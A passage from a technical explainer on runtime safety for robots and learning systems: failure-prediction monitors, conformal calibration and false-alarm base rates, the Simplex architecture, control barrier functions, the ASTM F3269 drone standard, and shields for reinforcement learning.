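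One approach is to measure how unfamiliar the current situation is. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, do this with two extra networks. The first has fixed random weights, and they train the second to reproduce its output on data from successful runs. The two outputs match closely in familiar situations but diverge in unfamiliar ones, which the second network was not trained on. Unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to failure, however, since a robot that learned on white towels may fold a green one well. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), unfamiliar input is not by itself a reliable sign of failure in modern general-purpose policies.

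Another approach is to request many plans for the same situation and measure how much they disagree. The average spread of the plans can be misleading. If half of them go left around a cup and half go right, the spread is large but every plan is good. Römer and colleagues instead divide the space into cells and calculate the entropy of the plans across the cells. Two tight clusters of equal size have an entropy of one bit, however far apart they are, while plans scattered over many cells have much higher entropy.

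Monitors can also compare successive plans. Each new plan overlaps with the previous one, and large differences in the overlap suggest erratic behaviour. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) uses this method, but a robot can also do the wrong thing consistently, so the paper adds a vision-language model that judges from images whether the task is progressing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also combines these two checks. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the plans that the policy already outputs, without requesting extra ones. It measures how much successive plans differ and how large the planned movements are, and it raised alarms before the failures became visible.

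If engineers have recordings of failures, they can train a small network to predict failure from the policy's internal activations. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) do this in *SAFECAST*. Römer and colleagues avoid this approach because causing failures on purpose can be dangerous and robots can fail in too many ways to record.

### Setting the threshold

Engineers must then choose the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. Many recent monitors use *conformal calibration*, which limits the rate of false alarms.

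Engineers record 50 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and sort the 50 numbers from lowest to highest. If they want a false alarm in at most 10 per cent of successful runs, they set the threshold at the 46th number. Now suppose the robot completes another successful run under the same conditions. Its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five. The probability of that is 5/51, or 9.8 per cent. In general, for *M* calibration runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of δ, the threshold is the score in position

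*k* = ⌈(*M* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The guarantee is an average over all the sets of calibration runs that engineers might have collected, so any particular set could give a somewhat higher rate.

The method assumes that the new run and the calibration runs are independent samples from the same conditions, but it makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Its guarantee does not cover missed failures and would hold even if the score were a random number. Römer and colleagues say that a guarantee about detecting failures would require data from failures.

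The number of calibration runs limits how low a false-alarm rate engineers can guarantee. Römer and colleagues had ten runs for each of their real-robot tasks. With that many, even setting the threshold at the highest recorded score guarantees only that at most one successful run in 11 causes a false alarm. Guaranteeing a lower rate would require at least one more run, because the threshold would have to be set at the 11th-lowest score.

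Some parts of a task are harder than others, so a score that is normal while the robot grasps an object may indicate a problem when it has barely moved. More elaborate versions therefore let the threshold vary over the run. The threshold at each moment is the average score at that moment plus a margin, set so that the required share of calibration runs stays below the threshold from start to finish.

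### How well the monitors work

Römer and colleagues combined their measures of unfamiliarity and disagreement into a monitor that raised an alarm only when both were too high. They tested it on five tasks, and made failures more likely by changing conditions such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the rope.

| Task | Test runs | Runs that failed | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs | Time of alarm, as share of maximum run length |
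|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 35% | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 58% | 84% | 38% | 28% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 300 | 65% | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 50% | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | 20 | 33% | 100% | 7% | 27% |

On average, the monitor detected 92 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 35 per cent of successful runs. In the rope task, the alarm came at about the 23rd of at most 70 planning steps, which would often leave time to intervene. However, alarm times were measured from the start of the run, so they do not show how long before the failure the alarm came. The real-robot results also rest on few runs. Detecting ten failures out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence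 level.

The false-alarm rates are much higher than the 1 to 10 per cent that the researchers had calibrated for, partly because these results use a simpler threshold that detects more failures but has no guarantee. With a guaranteed threshold, false alarms fell to 16 per cent, but detection fell from 91 to 72 per cent. Römer and colleagues attribute the remaining excess over the target to the changed conditions in the tests, which the guarantee does not cover.

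Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report similar results from the Toyota Research Institute in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* Their two-armed robot folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. To make the folding harder, they crumpled the towel and put a spatula next to it. To make the cleaning harder, they gave the robot a green towel when it had trained only with white and grey ones. They compared nine ways of calculating the score, and measured accuracy as the mean of two rates, the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. On the real robot, the best method for each test averaged about 74 per cent. Nobody would know in advance which method would be best for a new task, so a working monitor would probably do worse. On average, the best methods raised the alarm before a successful run would have finished.

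When Xu and colleagues calibrated the thresholds only on familiar conditions, some monitors flagged nearly every successful run in changed conditions. The researchers note that many of these runs were slow or jerky and perhaps should not have counted as successes. One method, which compares successive plans, took 1.45 seconds per step and was too slow to use on the real robot. The researchers' preferred score took about 0.04 seconds.

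Rajaprakash and colleagues tried to prepare the monitor for such changes by adding runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. On a real robot arm, this raised the monitor's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54 with a policy called π<sub>0</sub>, and from 0.75 to 0.81 with a second policy, π<sub>0</sub>-FAST. F1 combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are real, and its maximum is 1. A monitor that raised an alarm in every run would have scored 0.73 with π<sub>0</sub>, because about 58 per cent of its test runs failed, and 0.77 with π<sub>0</sub>-FAST. By this measure, the monitor was still far from useful for π<sub>0</sub>.

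### Why most alarms may be false

Failures are common in these experiments because the researchers provoked them. On a robot that rarely fails, most of the alarms will be false, even with a much better monitor.

Suppose a monitor detects 95 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in only 2 per cent of successful episodes, and the robot fails once in every 1,000 episodes. In 100,000 episodes there will be 100 failures, of which the monitor detects 95. There will also be 99,900 successes, and 2 per cent of those is 1,998 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

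95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

If Henry made 200 trips a day, the staff would respond to about four false alarms daily and see a real failure every five days. They might well start ignoring the alarms.

The same calculation applies to the rope-folding test, in which half of the 20 runs failed. The monitor detected all ten failures and raised about three false alarms, so around 77 per cent of its alarms were real. If the robot failed once in 1,000 runs and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, only about one in 300 alarms would be real.

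For half of the alarms to be real at that failure rate, the 95 per cent monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,050 successful episodes. To guarantee this with conformal calibration, engineers would have to record roughly 1,050 successful runs and set the threshold at the highest score in any of them. A threshold that high might miss many failures. Engineers could instead require two monitors to agree. If each had the original error rates and their errors were independent, about 69 per cent of joint alarms would be real, and the pair would still detect 90 per cent of failures. In practice, an odd shadow might well trigger both monitors, which would make joint false alarms more common than if the errors were independent.

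False alarms also tend to occur in unusual situations, where they can do the most harm. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a severe upset when their displays went blank. The display system had reset itself after measuring a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second, which its designers considered impossible. On a normal flight, such a reading would almost certainly be a sensor fault, but Rushby notes that this roll was real.

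### What changes over a long deployment

A calibrated threshold becomes less reliable as conditions diverge from those of the calibration runs. Over a year, a care home may rearrange its furniture, winter will dim the light, and the robot's grippers and wheels will wear. Any of these changes can raise the scores of runs that still succeed.

A small shift in the scores of successful runs can cause many more false alarms. Suppose the highest scores of successful runs follow a bell curve and the threshold is set so that 2 per cent exceed it. If the average rises by one standard deviation, about 15 per cent will exceed it. If one in 1,000 episodes fails, the share of alarms that correspond to actual failures would then fall from 4.5 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

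Software updates can cause a more sudden shift. The monitors from Römer et al. and Rajaprakash et al. both read the policy's internal signals, so a company like Astribot, which retrains its robots' policies after delivery, would have to recalibrate such a monitor after each update and probably retrain it too.

Rajaprakash and colleagues included likely changes in the calibration data, but they say this does not restore the formal guarantee and that detection may still get worse under changes they did not include. Xu and colleagues instead calibrated a separate threshold on successful runs from each new setting, which generally worked better on their real robot. For a robot in use, someone would have to keep recording which runs succeeded. Regular recalibration can also hide a gradual decline in performance. If a worn gripper makes the robot a little clumsier each month and engineers keep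 adding its latest successes to the calibration data, the monitor will gradually start classifying clumsy runs as normal.

The monitor's design assumes that current conditions match the calibration runs, and engineers can partly check this by counting alarms. If Henry's monitor should raise about four false alarms in 200 trips but raises 30 alarms, conditions have almost certainly changed, even if nobody has checked which alarms were real. Missed failures are harder to notice. If an update lowers all the scores, the monitor will raise fewer alarms and Henry will appear to be doing better until someone compares the alarms with a record of which trips went wrong.

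## Deciding when to take control from the primary controller

For physical limits such as distance and speed, engineers can often use the laws of motion to calculate how long the robot has left to avoid an accident. A monitor can then hand over control while the fallback controller can still prevent the accident. An alarm from a learned monitor does not show how much time is left.

The monitor must take control early enough to prevent the robot from breaking the rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away. The car still satisfies the rule against hitting walls, but no brakes could stop it in time.

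### The safe set

For a car driving straight at a wall, the state consists of the distance *d* to the wall and the speed *v*. The *constraint set* contains every state that satisfies the safety constraints at this moment. Here, that means every state with *d* ≥ 0, including those in which the car is two feet from the wall.

The *safe set* is smaller than the constraint set because it contains only states from which an available control law can keep the constraints satisfied from then on. Formally, a safe set is a subset of the constraint set that is *forward invariant* under a control law, meaning that a system that starts in the set and follows that law never leaves it. The safe set depends on the control law as well as the machine, so a car that only coasts has a smaller safe set than the same car braking.

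Suppose the car can brake at 1 metre per second squared at most. From speed *v* it needs *v*²/2 metres to stop, so it is safe as long as *v*²/2 ≤ *d*. Hobbs and colleagues write this as a margin that must not become negative:

*h*(*x*) = 2*d* − *v*² ≥ 0

With 50 metres left, the highest safe speed is √100, or 10 metres per second. At 10.5 metres per second, the car would hit the wall at 3.2 metres per second even if it braked fully from that distance.

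Under full braking, 2*d* and *v*² both fall by 2 for every metre the car travels. The margin between them therefore stays the same until the car stops, which keeps the car in the safe set.

Any delay lowers the safe speed. If the brakes respond one second late and the car holds its speed until then, it needs *v* + *v*²/2 metres to stop, and the highest safe speed at 50 metres drops to about 9.05 metres per second. If the primary controller spends that second accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, the limit is about 8.10 metres per second.

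### The Simplex architecture

Sha described the Simplex architecture in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, although Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and others. According to Foo's slides, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha argued that reliability depends less on having different versions of a program than on one simple, reliable core that secures the critical functions.

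A later position paper by Sha, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list through a verified component that prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any item. If the fast program finishes on time, a simple check shows whether the list is in order. If it is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

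A monitor often can't check a steering or braking command in this way, because it can't tell whether the command is right. Sha's solution is to make the easier check of whether the system would still be within its stability margin after carrying out the command. Crenshaw's dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), which Sha supervised, expresses this condition as a requirement that using the complex controller's command now must not prevent the simple controller from ensuring safety later.

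Suppose a monitor checks the car ten times a second. The car is 50 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 9.9 metres per second, so its margin is 100 − 98.01 = 1.99. One cycle then runs as follows.

1. The primary controller requests full acceleration, 1 metre per second squared. The fallback controller has full braking ready.
2. The monitor predicts where the requested command would take the car in a tenth of a second. It would be 49.005 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second.
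3. The monitor calculates the margin there, 98.01 − 100 = −1.99. The predicted state is outside the safe set.
4. The switch sends the fallback's command to the car instead. A tenth of a second later the car is 49.015 metres away at 9.8 metres per second, and its margin is still 1.99.

The monitor would have allowed a request to hold the speed at 9.9, because that would have left a margin of 0.01. The car can never leave the safe set, because in each cycle either the monitor has confirmed that the next state is safe or the fallback keeps the car where it can still stop.

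Other designs test only the current state. The fallback takes over when the margin falls below a small threshold:

*h*(*x*) < ε

Hobbs and colleagues print this inequality reversed, which would put the fallback in control deep inside the safe set and the primary controller in control at its edge. Their explanation makes clear that they mean the version given here.

The threshold has to cover the most margin the primary controller can use up before the next check. At 10 metres per second, a tenth of a second of full acceleration reduces the car's margin by about 4, so the threshold ε must be at least that large. The fallback would then take over at about 9.8 metres per second when the wall is 50 metres away. If the monitor checked only once a second, engineers would need a much larger threshold.

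An early Simplex prototype, which balanced a rod by moving a cart back and forth on a track, used two nested regions for the same purpose. The engineers calculated an outer region of rod angles and cart positions, beyond which the rod would fall, and a smaller region inside it. The complex controller had control only within the inner region. According to Crenshaw, this let developers upload untested control programs while the cart was running, without worrying that the rod would fall.

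Sha finds the same principle in the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and optimised for a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. For this to work, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region where the secondary one could keep it stable. Zheng and colleagues now propose Simplex for machines whose primary controller includes foundation models.

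### Calculating the safe set in advance or during operation

The car's safe set can be written as a short formula, but one is hard to find for a walking robot or an arm with many joints. Engineers can look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that behaves like energy and never increases under a given control law. If its value starts below some level, the system under that law can never reach a state where the value is above that level.

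Hobbs and colleagues work through this for a weight on a damped spring, whose position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1. Their Lyapunov function gives an elliptical safe set that covers about 69 per cent of the permitted states. Larger safe sets exist, so a monitor that relied on this one would sometimes intervene unnecessarily. Yang, Islam and colleagues use *barrier certificates*, a related kind of proof, to find the region from which the fallback can guarantee recovery. The switch compares the current state with that region at every time step.

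The monitor can simulate the fallback during operation instead of using the formula. In each cycle, it simulates the car carrying out the primary controller's command once and then braking fully. It allows the command only if the simulated car stops before the wall.

The simulation must run until the car reaches a state that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, 50 metres from the wall, takes 10 seconds to stop. A simulation of only the first three seconds would end with the car 24.5 metres from the wall and still moving at 7 metres per second, so it would show no collision but could not rule out a later one.

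Simulation works better than a stored safe set when the surroundings change. If someone parks a trolley in front of Henry, the monitor only has to add the trolley to the next simulation, whereas engineers might have to recalculate the set. But simulated trajectories become less accurate the further ahead they run, and the computer must finish them within each cycle. A simulation also checks only separate points along the path, so it could miss a thin obstacle between two of them unless engineers use finer steps or add a buffer.

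Many systems combine the two methods. Engineers calculate a modest safe set beforehand, and the monitor simulates only until the fallback reaches that set. A larger set allows a shorter simulation.

### Returning control

An *unlatched* switch returns control to the primary controller as soon as the condition for intervening no longer holds. This can make the machine jerk back and forth. Suppose the car's brakes are slightly stronger than the model assumes. Braking then raises the margin above the threshold, the primary controller regains control and accelerates, the margin drops again, and the brakes come back on. The car may remain safe throughout, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that rapid switching can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make the ride unpleasant.

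A *latched* switch leaves the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the machine reaching a particular state or a person approving the change. The F-16's ground-collision system is latched in this sense, because it holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground.

For a robot like Henry, latching would waste staff time if someone had to restart it after every false alarm. Two thresholds offer an intermediate solution. The fallback might take over when the margin falls below 4 and return control only when the margin exceeds 10, so that small fluctuations do not cause repeated switching.

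### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

With a switch, the car gets either full acceleration or full braking, even when easing off the accelerator would be enough. A *control barrier function* allows a smaller correction. It is a margin *h*(*x*) with the property that, from every safe state, at least one available command satisfies

*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which the margin would change under command *u*. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and grows as the margin grows. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, and once it reaches zero it may not shrink at all. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the safety filter chooses the one closest to what the primary controller requested:

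*u*<sub>act</sub> = the *u* that minimises |*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>|²

For the car, *u* is the acceleration. The distance falls at rate *v* and the speed changes at rate *u*, so the margin 2*d* − *v*² changes at the rate −2*v*(1 + *u*). With the simplest choice, α(*h*) = *h*, the condition becomes

*u* ≤ *h*/(2*v*) − 1

Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall at 9 metres per second and the primary controller requests full acceleration, *u* = 1. The margin is 100 − 81 = 19, so the largest command the filter permits is 19/18 − 1, or about 0.06, which is a very slight acceleration. If the primary controller had requested gentle braking at −0.2, the filter would have passed the command unchanged.

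The choice of α determines how early the filter steps in. The table shows the largest acceleration the filter permits at 50 metres, for α(*h*) = *h* and for the more cautious α(*h*) = *h*/2. A negative number means the car has to brake.

| Speed (m/s) | Margin | Largest *u* with α(*h*) = *h* | Largest *u* with α(*h*) = *h*/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51 | 1 (no limit) | 0.82 |
| 8 | 36 | 1 (no limit) | 0.13 |
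| 9 | 19 | 0.06 | −0.47 |
| 9.5 | 9.75 | −0.49 | −0.74 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Both versions brake fully at the edge of the safe set, but the cautious one starts limiting the car sooner and changes its behaviour more gradually. Both make the smallest correction needed at each moment, whereas a filter that considered the whole trip might slow the car slightly earlier and avoid hard braking later.

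The car can always satisfy the condition, because full braking makes *ḣ* zero and α(*h*) is never negative inside the safe set. Engineers can't use the distance to the wall alone as the margin, because it changes at the rate −*v*, which doesn't contain *u*, so the condition would place no limit on the command. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers have extended the method to such constraints.

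With several constraints and several motors, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle, which needs more computing power than a switch. Hobbs and colleagues compared the approaches in a simulation in which the primary controller demanded full acceleration towards an obstacle. Each method kept the system safe, whether it used a stored safe set or simulated the fallback. The barrier filters intervened more smoothly than the switches but were slightly more conservative, because α limits how fast the system can approach the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend a backup controller for cases where the filter can't find a solution.

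### What the guarantee depends on

The car example shows how much margin the guarantee needs when the real machine differs from the model in ordinary ways. Each row except the last changes one thing and gives the highest safe speed at 50 metres.

| Condition | Highest safe speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Everything matches the model | 10.00 |
| A slope or wind pushes the car towards the wall at up to 0.1 m/s² | 9.49 |
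| Distance reading up to 2 m too high, speed reading up to 0.2 m/s too low | 9.60 (as measured) |
| Brakes 20 per cent weaker than modelled | 8.94 |
| Braking starts one second late while the car accelerates | 8.10 |
| All of these together | 6.27 (as measured) |

A car that made every allowance at once would have to drive more than a third slower. If engineers leave out an allowance, the car can crash even though the monitor works as designed. If the brakes are 20 per cent weaker than modelled, a car that starts braking at the supposed limit of 10 metres per second hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second.

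For disturbances such as wind, engineers can require the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance up to a stated maximum. Hobbs and colleagues show that if the possible disturbances form a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners, engineers need to test only the corners. For a single push along the road, the corners are the strongest push towards the wall and the strongest push away from it. If the stated maximum is too low, a gust that exceeds it can carry the machine out of the safe set, however many cases engineers test.

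Errors in the state estimate may be harder to bound. If engineers know that a scanner is never off by more than two metres, they can subtract two metres from its readings, but a neural network that estimates distance from camera images may have no known maximum error. Zheng and colleagues point to work on statistical limits for perception errors. A barrier filter that relies on such limits has the same restrictions as the learned monitors' calibrated thresholds.

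Crenshaw dealt with unreliable position estimates in a University of Illinois laboratory testbed, where a camera tracked nine small cars. In 2004, the cars sometimes collided. Crenshaw changed the vision software to locate and identify the cars more accurately and to report a confidence level for each position, so that other components could stop a car when its location was too uncertain. In trials, the new software reported the cars correctly at least 99 per cent of the time.

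This helps only when the software detects that its position estimate is uncertain, since a wrong position reported with high confidence would not stop the car. A 1 per cent error rate can also mean frequent errors. If a system with that rate updated a car's position ten times a second, it would produce a wrong position every ten seconds on average. Crenshaw acknowledges the same weakness in the balancing-rod prototype, which could not have kept the rod upright with a faulty sensor.

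Sha requires that the simple controller meet its computing deadlines and that faults in the complex controller be unable to corrupt it. If the two shared a processor, the complex controller could violate these requirements by using up processor time or overwriting the simple controller's memory. The physical recovery has a deadline too. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, object that existing methods for designing backup controllers don't consider how quickly the machine must return to a safe course. A controller can be stable in the long run and still take too long to correct a particular error.

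### How the ASTM standard uses the architecture

ASTM's standard for drones, F3269, defines the safety limits separately from the point of intervention. *Predefined bounds* are the limits the aircraft must never cross, and crossing one counts as a failure of the whole safety arrangement. The *trigger threshold*, derived from those bounds, is the limit at which the monitor hands control to a fallback controller, which ASTM calls a recovery function. In the car example, the wall would be the predefined bound, and *h*(*x*) = ε would be the trigger threshold. Either limit may change during flight, but engineers must determine both at design time.

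The monitor may watch the aircraft's behaviour, the unverified function's output or both. The input manager compares independent measurements with each other and with known models of behaviour. For example, if the altimeter showed a steady height while the satellite receiver showed a steep descent, the comparison could reveal a problem. Nagarajan and colleagues, who include staff of the US aviation regulator and Boeing, advise designers to prevent rapid switching when the monitor returns control.

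The available monitors and recovery functions limit where the aircraft may fly. Every condition in which the unverified function is supposed to operate needs a monitor that can detect the function's misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If a drone's only recovery function is to land straight down, that may be enough over a field but not over a lake, however good the monitor is. The engineers must then add another recovery function, such as flying back to shore, or prohibit flights over the lake.

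The more serious a failure of the unverified function would be, the higher the assurance level that the safety components need. If an autopilot failure could destroy the aircraft, the monitor, switch and recovery function would all need the highest level. In return, ASTM expects manufacturers to be able to revise the unverified function after certification with few changes to the approval. This applies only while the new version stays within the conditions that the monitor and recovery function cover. For example, a retrained controller that flies faster could need a new trigger threshold.

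Nagarajan and colleagues say that the revision focuses on high-level requirements and leaves the implementation of the monitor, switch and recovery function to designers. A manufacturer can therefore use a stored safe set or a simulated recovery. Hobbs and colleagues add that the 2021 version allows for filters that do more than switch. The manufacturer must still provide evidence that its threshold leaves enough time to recover.

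## Shields that block unsafe actions of learning systems

A short formula can describe the braking car's safe set. Other machines choose between a few separate actions, such as opening or closing a valve, and must follow rules about the order and timing of those actions. For these machines, a program can search a model of the machine in advance to find which actions are safe in each situation. This produces a shield, a safety filter that permits only actions after which the machine can keep following its rules.

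Researchers mostly use shields with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its policy (how it chooses actions) to collect more reward. Without a shield, an agent learns that an action is dangerous by taking it. Penalties for accidents cannot prevent the first accident, and the agent may still cause later ones if the dangerous route brings enough reward to outweigh the penalties.

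### Computing a shield by solving a game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent controls the inlet valve and tries to learn which water levels save energy. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

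The method starts from two automata. The first, the abstraction, describes what the tank can do. For example, if the tank holds 50 litres and the valve is open, it may hold anything from 50 to 52 litres a second later. The abstraction needs no probabilities and can leave out the heater. The second, the safety automaton, tracks whether the rules are followed and enters an error state as soon as the behaviour of the tank or the valve violates one.

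A program combines the two into a game with 602 states, which record the water level, the valve's position and how long the valve must stay there. The environment chooses how much water flows, within the limits of the abstraction, and the system chooses the valve's position. The system wins if it never reaches the error state.

The program solves the game by working backwards from failure. It first removes every state in which the environment can cause a failure whatever the system does. Then it removes every state from which the environment can force the tank into a removed state, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The steps near the top of the tank are as follows.

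1. At 98 litres, with the valve bound to stay open for one more second, two litres may flow in and none out. That would fill the tank to 100, so the program removes this state.
2. At 96 litres, with two more seconds to go, the tank may reach the state that the program has just removed. It removes this one too.
3. At 94 litres, with the valve closed and free to move, opening it could lead to the removed state at 96 litres, but keeping it closed is safe. The program keeps this state and blocks only the opening.

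The remaining states form the *winning region*, which corresponds to the car's safe set. In each of them, the system has at least one action that keeps it inside the region whatever the environment does, and the shield permits exactly those actions. The agent therefore may not open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres. It may not close the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could remove three litres and the level must stay at 1 or more.

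Suppose that one litre drains away in the first second, and that afterwards as much water as possible flows in and none flows out.

| Second | Level (litres) | Valve | Agent requests | Shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | closed, free to move | open | closed |
| 1 | 93 | closed, free to move | open | open or closed |
| 2 | 95 | open for 1 second | closed | open |
| 3 | 97 | open for 2 seconds | closed | open |
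| 4 | 99 | open for 3 seconds | open | closed |

A check covering only the next second would have allowed the agent to open the valve at 94 litres, since 96 is still below the limit. Two seconds later, the tank could have held 98 litres, and the valve would still have had to stay open.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some behaviour that the abstraction allows could then lead to a violation, whatever the agent did next. If the starting state lies outside the winning region, no shield can enforce the rules, and engineers find this out before the machine runs. The construction works for any safety property that engineers can turn into an automaton, including some ethical norms.

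### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. The agent then learns as if the unsafe actions did not exist. Algorithms guaranteed to find the best policy in an ordinary environment still find the best policy that uses only permitted actions, provided they can observe the shield's state, such as how long the valve must stay open. The algorithm must also handle a list of actions that changes at every step.

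A *post-shield* lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. This works with any learning algorithm and with policies that are already trained. During learning, engineers have to decide what the agent should learn from a correction. Suppose the agent tries to open the valve at 94 litres, the shield keeps it closed, and the tank uses little energy in the next second. If the agent credits the reward to its own request, it learns that opening the valve at 94 litres is good. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, warn of this kind of bias. Engineers can penalise the request instead, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. With either approach, the shield has to stay on after training.

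Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. The agent can then learn about several actions in one step. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid while another robot circled the centre. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the shortest route. In another test, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

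### Allowing a small risk

A shield of this kind blocks every action that could possibly end in a violation. On a slippery floor that may be almost every action, since a robot that moves at all has some chance of sliding into something. *Probabilistic shields* therefore permit actions whose estimated risk is low enough. They use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. In Pranger and Könighofer's version, the risk of taking action *a* in state *s* is

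risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *r*(*s*′)

where *P* is the probability of moving to state *s*′, and *r*(*s*′) is the chance of an accident from there if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield permits the action if its risk does not exceed a threshold. If no action meets the threshold, it permits the least risky ones. The earlier *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) instead compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it if it adds too much risk.

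It is easy to mistake the threshold for a limit on the chance of an accident over a whole run. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show why it isn't one. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a robot passes two places where it can take either a safe detour or a shortcut with a 10 per cent chance of an accident. After that it has to cross a third place, where a 10 per cent risk is unavoidable. The threshold is 20 per cent. At the first shortcut, the risk is

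0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

because the calculation assumes that the robot will take the detour next time. The risk at the second shortcut is also 0.19, so the shield permits both. A robot that takes both has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 27.1 per cent.

The gap widens over a long deployment. If every step offers an action with a 1 per cent risk and a safe way to continue afterwards, a 1 per cent threshold permits the risky action every time. If the system takes that action at each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one accident is 63 per cent.

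A shield can avoid this by tracking the risk the agent has already taken. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attaches a remaining safety level to each state, and *ProSh* (2025) uses a similar budget for agents without a known model. In the example, the robot would start with a budget of 20 per cent. If it took the first shortcut and got through, its remaining budget would be (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or 11.1 per cent. The shield would then block the second shortcut, which has a risk of 19 per cent, and the total risk would stay at 19 per cent.

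Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, even one that remembers everything, can both keep every policy within a probabilistic safety limit and leave alone every policy that already meets it. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a harmless button and a button that causes an accident, and the probability of an accident must not exceed 50 per cent. A policy that presses the dangerous button in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that presses it in both rooms always causes an accident. When the robot is about to press the dangerous button in one room, the shield can't tell what it would have done in the other, so it can't tell whether the policy meets the limit.

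Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible in the other room. It never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it can let the total risk exceed it. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst and always keeps the risk within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a shield that allows only the safest actions. Another shield starts with the safest actions and, after each episode, adds choices that the agent has proposed, as long as even the worst policy it would then allow meets the limit. This shield is safe throughout and permits more, although it may need a large record of past choices. Adding choices in the middle of an episode would break the safety guarantee.

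### Experiments with known and learned models

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields in two small grid worlds, with five training runs for each setting. In one, the agent had to get past lava on slippery tiles. With thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent, shielded agents collected high rewards early and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the other world, an opponent patrolled the grid, and the shield assumed the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent. Both shields had an unusual advantage because software had generated their models directly from the simulated worlds.

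For a real machine, engineers may know which outcomes are possible but not how likely each one is. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) let the shield learn these probabilities while the agent trains. Their program counts how often each action leads to each outcome and calculates a range for every probability. Every 1,000 episodes, it recomputes the shield using the worst case within those ranges. The standard shield looked 100 steps ahead with a threshold of 5 per cent, and the researchers repeated each setting 100 times.

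The shield only partly protected the agent during learning, because in 5 per cent of its steps the agent took a random action whether or not the shield permitted it. Without these random actions, the shield might have kept blocking safe actions because it lacked data about them.

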